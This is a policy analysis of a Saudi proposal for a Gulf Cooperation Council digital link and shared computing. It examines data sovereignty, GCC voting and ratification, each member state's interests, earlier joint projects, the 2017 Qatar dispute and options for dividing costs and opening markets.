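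Banks' regulators must also be able to inspect their records at any time, including during a dispute with the host. A central bank could reasonably let a bank use a neighbour's data centre if a complete, current copy of its records stayed at home.

Military plans, intelligence files and the master encryption keys should not leave the country. A neighbour has the strongest motive to read them and could justify doing so on grounds of its own national security. An agreement between the six states is unlikely to be strong enough to make that risk worthwhile.

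Under Bahrain's decree, an AI model that one foreign hospital trains there would probably count as that hospital's content. If hospitals in Kuwait and Oman trained a model there together, Kuwait and Oman could each claim exclusive jurisdiction over it. The hospitals would need to choose one governing law before training began, and agree what to do if a patient in either country demanded the removal of their data.

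### Signs that data sovereignty is secure

Bahrain's decree shows that a Gulf state can write the necessary law and offer it to foreigners. For the six states, the clearest signs of progress would be:

- a published GCC treaty, or agreements between pairs of members, that lets specified kinds of data cross borders;
- an enacted Saudi hub law, with at least one other GCC state approved to use it;
- written rules on emergencies, conflicting court orders and the return of data, with an arbitrator whom the host doesn't control;
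- an independent audit confirming that customers hold their own keys and receive logs of every attempt to access their data.

The best test of whether a country still controls its data would be a real dispute. If Saudi police wanted a Kuwaiti hospital's file and had to go through a Kuwaiti court to get it, that would show that Kuwait still controlled its data.

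## Getting six governments to agree, pay and open their markets

Any GCC member can block a joint digital link by voting against it. If none does, each state still has to ratify the agreement, pay its share and change its own rules. By early December 2026, no government had publicly shown that the Saudi proposal had moved beyond the two offices that received it.

### How a proposal becomes binding

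A member can start the process by sending a paper to the Secretariat, as Saudi Arabia did. Officials from the six telecoms ministries would normally study it, and the undersecretaries would draft a recommendation for their ministers. The finance ministers, who have their own GCC committee, would want to examine the cost. The foreign ministers would then prepare the item for the Supreme Council, where the heads of state decide.

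Under the GCC Charter of 1981, each state has one vote in the Supreme Council and one in the Ministerial Council. At least four of the six must attend. Procedural decisions need a majority, while substantive decisions need the approval of every member that votes.

A state can therefore stay out of a vote without blocking the others. If the UAE abstained on the digital link and the other five voted in favour, the decision would pass, but the five could not realistically make the UAE pay for it. The members might treat a request for a feasibility study as procedural, but they could hardly treat a decision to found and fund a company that way.

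After the leaders approve an agreement, each state ratifies it under its own constitution. Oman ratified the electricity link agreement by royal decree. Kuwait's constitution requires a law for treaties that involve unbudgeted spending, which used to give its elected parliament a chance to object. The emir suspended parliament in May 2024 for up to four years, so the government can now pass such a law by decree.

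Value-added tax shows how long this last stage can take. The six states agreed on a common framework for the tax in 2016. Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced it in January 2018, Bahrain a year later and Oman in 2021, while Kuwait and Qatar put it off.

The telecoms ministers can move faster when their own regulators have the necessary powers. For example, they agreed to cut the price of mobile roaming between GCC states, and the regulators phased in the cuts from April 2016. Regulators could similarly order telecom companies to disclose cable routes or connect at borders, but they could not set up a jointly owned operator.

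### The proposal since October

The telecoms undersecretaries seem to meet once a year, shortly before their ministers, and Al-Arab's list of the topics they sent to the ministers in September did not include the digital link. If the proposal has to wait for the next regular round, the undersecretaries would consider it in about September 2027, the ministers a month later and the leaders that December. A special meeting or an order from the heads of state could speed this up.

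The foreign ministers also met in Manama on 18 October, for the 168th session of the Ministerial Council (Gulf Times, *Qatar participates in 168th session of GCC Ministerial Council*, 2026). Shabiba's headline on the meeting mentions water and electricity links but no digital one. The foreign ministers are unlikely to have considered a recommendation from the telecoms ministers, who were meeting the same day.

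Ten days later, the ministers responsible for digital government had another chance to discuss the idea. Gulf Times' *Qatar Participates in 10th meeting of GCC Ministerial Committee for digital government* (2026) lists the topics as joint projects, government services, shared expertise and the use of modern technology, but doesn't mention the link or shared computing. The newspaper dates the meeting to Thursday 29 October, but it probably took place on Wednesday, because Alyaum had reported on it by about 3 a.m. on Thursday.

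This is weak evidence that the proposal has stalled, because the committee deals more with online services than with cables. Ahmed Alsuwaiyan, the governor of Saudi Arabia's Digital Government Authority, led the Saudi delegation, so Alswaha was apparently not there to argue for it. Still, these ministers run many of the services that would need backup sites abroad, so the meeting would have been a good place for Saudi Arabia to look for its first customers.

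The GCC's leaders usually hold their annual summit in December, and in 2025 they met in Bahrain on 3 December. By 5 December 2026, no known summit communiqué had recorded a decision on the digital link. The presidency rotates in Arabic alphabetical order, so Saudi Arabia follows Bahrain. If the leaders keep to that order, Saudi officials will soon chair the committees that consider their own proposal. They could then set the agenda but would still need the other states' votes.

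### What each government wants

Only three of the six governments have said anything publicly relevant to the proposal, and only Saudi Arabia has endorsed it. The interests in the table are inferences from each state's geography, existing projects and past conduct.

| State | Public position | Probable interest |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Proposed the link and offered sites and power | Customers for its data centres and a central role in Gulf networks |
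| UAE | No known statement | More routes to Europe, without giving up its lead in AI |
| Qatar | Supports Gulf digital integration in general | A further route abroad that Saudi Arabia cannot use as leverage |
| Kuwait | No known statement | Computing that does not add to its summer power shortage |
| Bahrain | Wants Gulf states to coordinate digital policies | Backup sites abroad, and foreign customers for its own |
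| Oman | No known statement | Income from cables that land on its ocean coast |

**Saudi Arabia** bases its case on scale and resilience. A large operator can spread its fixed costs over more customers, and the kingdom has more than half of the GCC's population. But scale mainly helps Saudi Arabia, which would be selling the capacity. Its neighbours should find the resilience argument more persuasive, since Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar have the fewest safe routes for their data.

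**The UAE** has the least need for a deal. It has about as much operating data centre capacity as Saudi Arabia, easier access to American chips and its own coast outside the Strait of Hormuz. It has little reason to help fill a competitor's data centres, or to accept common rules that might complicate its arrangement with Washington.

The UAE does have some reasons to join. A guaranteed route across Saudi Arabia would give it another way to reach Europe, and the Iranian strikes showed the value of keeping copies of data far from the Gulf coast. Shared standards could help Emirati cloud companies sell to Saudi ministries. The UAE will probably support the network link and perhaps mutual backup, but keep control of its AI chips.

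**Qatar** has been the most forthcoming of the other five governments. The Peninsula's *Qatar reaffirms commitment to GCC digital cooperation* (2026) covered Qatar's part in the October telecoms meeting, and its minister, Al Mannai, spoke in favour of digital integration again at the digital government meeting. Neither statement endorses the Saudi text. Qatar would gain a lot from a new route, but less if Saudi Arabia could close it.

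**Bahrain** has spoken mostly as holder of the presidency. Its deputy prime minister, Sheikh Khalid bin Abdullah Al Khalifa, told the visiting delegations in late October that the GCC states should keep coordinating their digital policies, according to Akhbar Al-Khaleej. He also called their security indivisible, but in remarks praising the media's conduct during the Iranian attacks. Bahrain would find it hard to oppose Saudi Arabia on this because it accepted a $10 billion support package from Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait in 2018 and needs to replace the AWS sites it lost.

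**Kuwait** could save electricity by renting computing from a neighbour, but it might lose some of the business that its own new data centres are meant to attract. **Oman** could earn more from its cables if its neighbours sent traffic through its ports, but it has also been the member most willing to refuse closer integration. Saudi Arabia proposed in 2011 that the GCC become a union, and Oman's foreign minister publicly rejected the idea two years later. The leaders kept the union on their agenda for years without creating it, which is a discouraging precedent for a Saudi initiative that the others have welcomed only in general terms.

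### The record of earlier projects

The GCC has completed some technical projects and left more ambitious ones unfinished for decades.

| Project | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union | Start in 2003, with a transition until 2005 | A common 5% tariff on most goods from 2003; leaders announced full operation in 2015, but disputes continued |
| Common currency | Issue it by 2010 | Oman withdrew in 2006 and the UAE in 2009; nobody has issued it |
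| Railway | Open a line from Kuwait to Oman by 2018 | States built parts of their own networks; the target moved to 2030 |
| Linked payments (AFAQ) | Connect the central banks' payment systems | In service since about the end of 2020, with members joining in stages |

**The customs union** was easy to start because most members could readily adopt a 5% tariff. Dividing the revenue was harder. The UAE collects the duty on goods that enter through Dubai, even if they are sold in Riyadh. The governments also disagreed about which products counted as Gulf-made. In July 2021 Saudi Arabia stopped giving preferential tariffs to goods from free zones, which hurt the UAE most.

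A shared computing market would have a similar problem. If a Kuwaiti ministry that gives preference to local suppliers uses a Saudi data centre with American chips, the two governments would need to agree whether the service counts as Gulf-made.

**The common currency** would have required members to give up control over interest rates, but the immediate dispute was over where to put the central bank. The UAE withdrew in May 2009, after the others chose Riyadh. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain went ahead with a treaty and a monetary council but never issued the currency. Members could have the same dispute over the headquarters of a digital authority, especially since Saudi Arabia already hosts the GCC Secretariat and the electricity authority.

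**The railway** needed less political trust but much more money. A section that ends at a border is of little use for international traffic until the neighbour builds its half, so each government had a reason to wait for the others. Some states have since gone ahead in pairs. The UAE and Oman set up a joint company to connect the port of Sohar to the Emirati network by rail, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar agreed in December 2025 to build a high-speed line between their capitals.

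**The payment system**, AFAQ, is the most encouraging comparison. The central banks jointly own the company that runs it, but each keeps its own currency and domestic payment system. Two banks could start using the connection before all six had joined. The central banks were also few in number, already knew how to work together and had their own funds.

The successful projects let each member benefit early and keep most of its authority. For example, four states were exchanging power over the electricity link before the UAE and Oman joined. Cost alone does not explain why some projects succeeded and others failed, because the currency failed more completely than the railway even though it would have cost far less to launch.

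A digital link could work like AFAQ if any two states could connect and benefit immediately. The "single system" that Alswaha described for data, computing, cloud and AI looks more like the currency, because six governments would have to accept common rules over assets they consider strategic. Saudi Arabia would improve its chances by separating the link from the single system in its proposal.

### Whether the members can rely on one another

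In June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut relations with Qatar and closed their ports and airspace to it. They accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and issued 13 demands, including that it close the television network Al Jazeera. Qatar denied the accusation and rejected the demands. The four countries restored relations with Qatar at a summit in the Saudi town of AlUla in January 2021, after Kuwait and the United States mediated.

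The dispute showed that GCC agreements offer little protection when several powerful members decide to ignore them. The charter lets the Supreme Council form a commission to settle disputes, but the commission played no visible part in this one. Qatar took its complaints to the International Court of Justice, the World Trade Organization and the UN's civil aviation body. A digital agreement would need an arbitrator who could act even if the leaders refused to meet.

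But some connections survived. Qatar kept sending about two billion cubic feet of gas a day to the UAE, which relied on it to generate electricity, through the Dolphin pipeline. The pipeline runs under the sea and avoids Saudi territory. Closing it would have cost Qatar income and forced the UAE to replace the fuel quickly in the middle of summer. Oman and Kuwait stayed neutral, and Qatar rerouted much of its shipping through Omani ports.

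A data link would have the same kind of protection if Saudi Arabia and its neighbours stored backups for each other, but not if every neighbour only bought from Saudi data centres.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE are on the same side in many disputes but have become economic and military rivals. In 2021 they quarrelled openly over oil production. That year Saudi Arabia also announced that, from 2024, its government would stop giving most contracts to foreign companies whose regional headquarters were in another country. Many of those headquarters were in Dubai.

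The most serious clash came in Yemen. In December 2025, separatists backed by the UAE seized territory near the Saudi border. On 30 December the Saudi-led coalition bombed a shipment at the port of Mukalla that it said contained weapons from the UAE for the separatists. The UAE denied sending them weapons and announced it would withdraw its remaining forces from Yemen.

Two months later, both countries came under Iranian attack. That gave them a strong reason to cooperate, but there is little firm evidence of how far they have repaired relations. The best sign is MEED's October report that the two would assess power trading and a direct grid connection. Official statements are less helpful because ministers profess unity whether relations are good or bad. On 28 October, for example, the GCC's information ministers called Gulf unity a shared responsibility and a steadfast commitment, according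 to Asharq Al-Awsat's *GCC Media Ministers Emphasize Shared Responsibility to Protect Gulf Cohesion, Counter Misinformation* (2026).

A cable often lasts 25 years, and a sensible planner would assume that the states could have another serious quarrel in that time. That risk is a reason to build several routes and write rules for disconnection in advance, but it doesn't justify rejecting the link, because the states have kept electricity and gas moving through difficult periods.

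### Dividing the bill

If the link cost $1 billion to build, each state would contribute the amounts in the table, shown in millions of dollars under three possible rules. The last column uses rough shares of the GCC's 2024 economic output.

| State | Equal shares | Electricity link shares | By size of economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 167 | 316 | 530 |
| UAE | 167 | 154 | 240 |
| Qatar | 167 | 117 | 95 |
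| Kuwait | 167 | 267 | 70 |
| Oman | 167 | 56 | 45 |
| Bahrain | 167 | 90 | 20 |

Kuwait would pay nearly four times as much under the electricity formula as it would if costs were divided by the size of each economy. It would have little reason to accept the higher figure, since the formula is based on savings on power plants. Bahrain would pay more than eight times as much under equal shares as under shares based on the size of its economy.

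The states that need the link most would ideally pay more, as they did for electricity. But those states, Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar, are also among the smaller economies, and Saudi Arabia would gain business from traffic that crosses its territory. The UAE could bargain hardest because it can most easily do without the link. If it stayed out and the cost did not fall, the other five would together have to pay another $154 million under the electricity formula.

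Saudi Arabia could avoid the argument by paying for the whole network. It could afford this hypothetical price and would earn some of the money back in fees. Its neighbours might then agree sooner, but they would own none of the network and have less say over access. A better compromise would be for Saudi Arabia to lend the poorer members their share of the capital and give them full voting rights.

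### Opening markets to Gulf companies

Alswaha supported his call for open markets with two figures, but Al-Madina's official summary gives no list, date or source for either.

When he counted more than 20 billion-dollar companies in the GCC, he probably meant "unicorns", or start-ups worth at least $1 billion, since the Gulf's stock exchanges list many more than 20 companies of that value. The number is plausible but depends on what one counts. Some lists would still count Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing company, as a Gulf success, and others would not, because Uber agreed to buy it for $3.1 billion. Investors set the value of private companies when they buy small stakes, so those valuations can also be out of date.

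The other figure, the Gulf's 95% share of the region's venture capital, depends on what counts as the region. If it means the Middle East and North Africa, start-ups in all the countries outside the GCC, including Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, would share the remaining 5%, or $100 million in a year when the whole region raised $2 billion. Egyptian companies alone have raised more than that in several recent years. A few very large Saudi and Emirati deals could push the Gulf's share to 95% in a particular year, so the claim may be right for a recent period but not as a lasting average.

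Neither figure shows that Gulf markets are open, because a start-up that raises a billion dollars in Riyadh can still be unable to sell to a ministry in Doha.

On paper, the six opened their markets long ago. Their Economic Agreement of 2001 promises citizens and companies of any member the same treatment as nationals in most economic activities, and the leaders launched a common market in 2008. In practice, an Omani cloud company that wanted to serve the Kuwaiti government would still face several obstacles:

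- it would need a local licence and approval from Kuwait's cybersecurity authorities, even if Oman had already approved its systems;
- it might have to keep certain data in Kuwait, and so pay for a second data centre;
- it would have to meet Kuwaiti rules on hiring citizens;
- it would compete with local bidders who already have contracts and often a government shareholder.

The last obstacle is particularly awkward because a government that lets in foreign competitors may reduce its own dividends. Governments or their investment funds own large stakes in most of the main Gulf telecom companies, including Saudi Arabia's stc, the UAE's e& and Qatar's Ooredoo.

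These companies have nevertheless expanded across the Gulf. Stc operates in Kuwait and Bahrain, Ooredoo in Kuwait and Oman, and e& owns a large stake in Mobily, a Saudi operator. They expanded by buying licences or shares one country at a time. A start-up with 30 employees can't afford to do that, so small firms like that would gain the most from common rules.

The GCC already requires toys and some electrical appliances to carry a "G-mark", which shows that they meet common Gulf safety rules. A manufacturer can test a toy once and sell it in all six states. The telecoms ministers could create a similar certificate for cloud services, starting with services that handle ordinary business data.

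Cloud security is harder to certify than toy safety because software changes every week and a hostile employee can bypass good equipment. Inspectors would need to return regularly, and each state would have to trust inspections done in the others. Security agencies will probably insist on separate approval for sensitive government systems, but a common certificate for everything else would save companies time and cost governments very little.

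### An authority, bilateral contracts or company agreements

The governments could put the link and the shared computing on three different legal footings.

| | Joint authority | Bilateral contracts | Company agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | All the members that join | Two governments at a time | Telecom and cloud companies, with regulators' permission |
| Who pays | Member states, directly or through fees | The two governments | Companies and their customers |
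| Likely time to start | Several years | Months to a few years | Months |
| Main strength | Common rules and guaranteed shares | Can start without the other four | Builds on existing cables and customers |
| Main weakness | Slow, and one member can delay it | Terms may differ between pairs | No duty to help a state in an emergency |

**A joint authority** would give small states the most protection. Bahrain would have a vote on prices and access, and could object if Saudi Arabia tried to favour its own traffic. The founders would first have to agree on the headquarters, cost shares and voting rules. They could save time by extending the electricity authority's mandate, because it already leases fibre and has the same six owners. But it has no experience of running data centres, so the extension should cover only the network.

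**Bilateral contracts** suit computing better. Kuwait could reserve space in one Saudi data centre, test a backup there and renew only if it worked. But if all six states signed separate contracts with one another, they would have 15 agreements, possibly with 15 definitions of an emergency. They could avoid inconsistent terms by writing one model contract and letting each pair fill in the price and capacity.

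Most of the Gulf's data already travels under **company agreements**, so they would be the quickest way to add capacity. But a telecom company will normally build only the spare capacity that its customers pay for, and governments would have to pay for priority for essential services or require it in licences.

The most realistic plan combines the three. Companies could expand the border connections now, under common rules from the regulators. Two willing governments could test mutual backup under a model contract. The members could then make a joint authority responsible for guaranteed network capacity, with a clause letting reluctant states join later. This plan would be less appealing than a single grand agreement, but Bahrain's hospitals would not have to wait for the members to settle a dispute over the authority's headquarters.

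Saudi Arabia may already be trying the bilateral approach alongside the GCC one. On the evening of Alswaha's speech, Al-Madina carried a headline about bilateral meetings to strengthen technology partnerships in the Gulf. Such meetings are routine, so they matter only if they lead to contracts.

### Where a decision would appear

The first sign of progress would be the words "digital link" on the undersecretaries' agenda or in a statement from the telecoms ministers. A decision to commission a feasibility study would be real but modest progress, since the electricity link had two studies before the leaders approved it. A study with a named contractor and a deadline would be a stronger sign than a reference to "continued coordination".

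The leaders would announce their approval in the communiqué of a GCC summit. They should then publish the agreement itself, including the cost shares, the voting rules, the terms for leaving and a way to settle disputes. The Secretariat could post it in the online collection of unified Gulf laws, which Albudaiwi launched in June 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *GCC Launches Platform for Unified Review of Gulf Legislation* (2026).

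Each state would publish its ratification in its official gazette, and its payments would appear in its budget or the operator's accounts. Payment would be the strongest evidence of commitment, because governments have often approved Gulf projects and then not funded them. The project could still succeed if only two or three states pay at first, provided they can use the link without waiting for the rest.

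Markets will have opened if a company can do business in another member country with less trouble than before. Good evidence would be an Omani cloud provider winning a Kuwaiti government contract using its Omani security certificate, or a published list of the approvals that each regulator now accepts from the other five.
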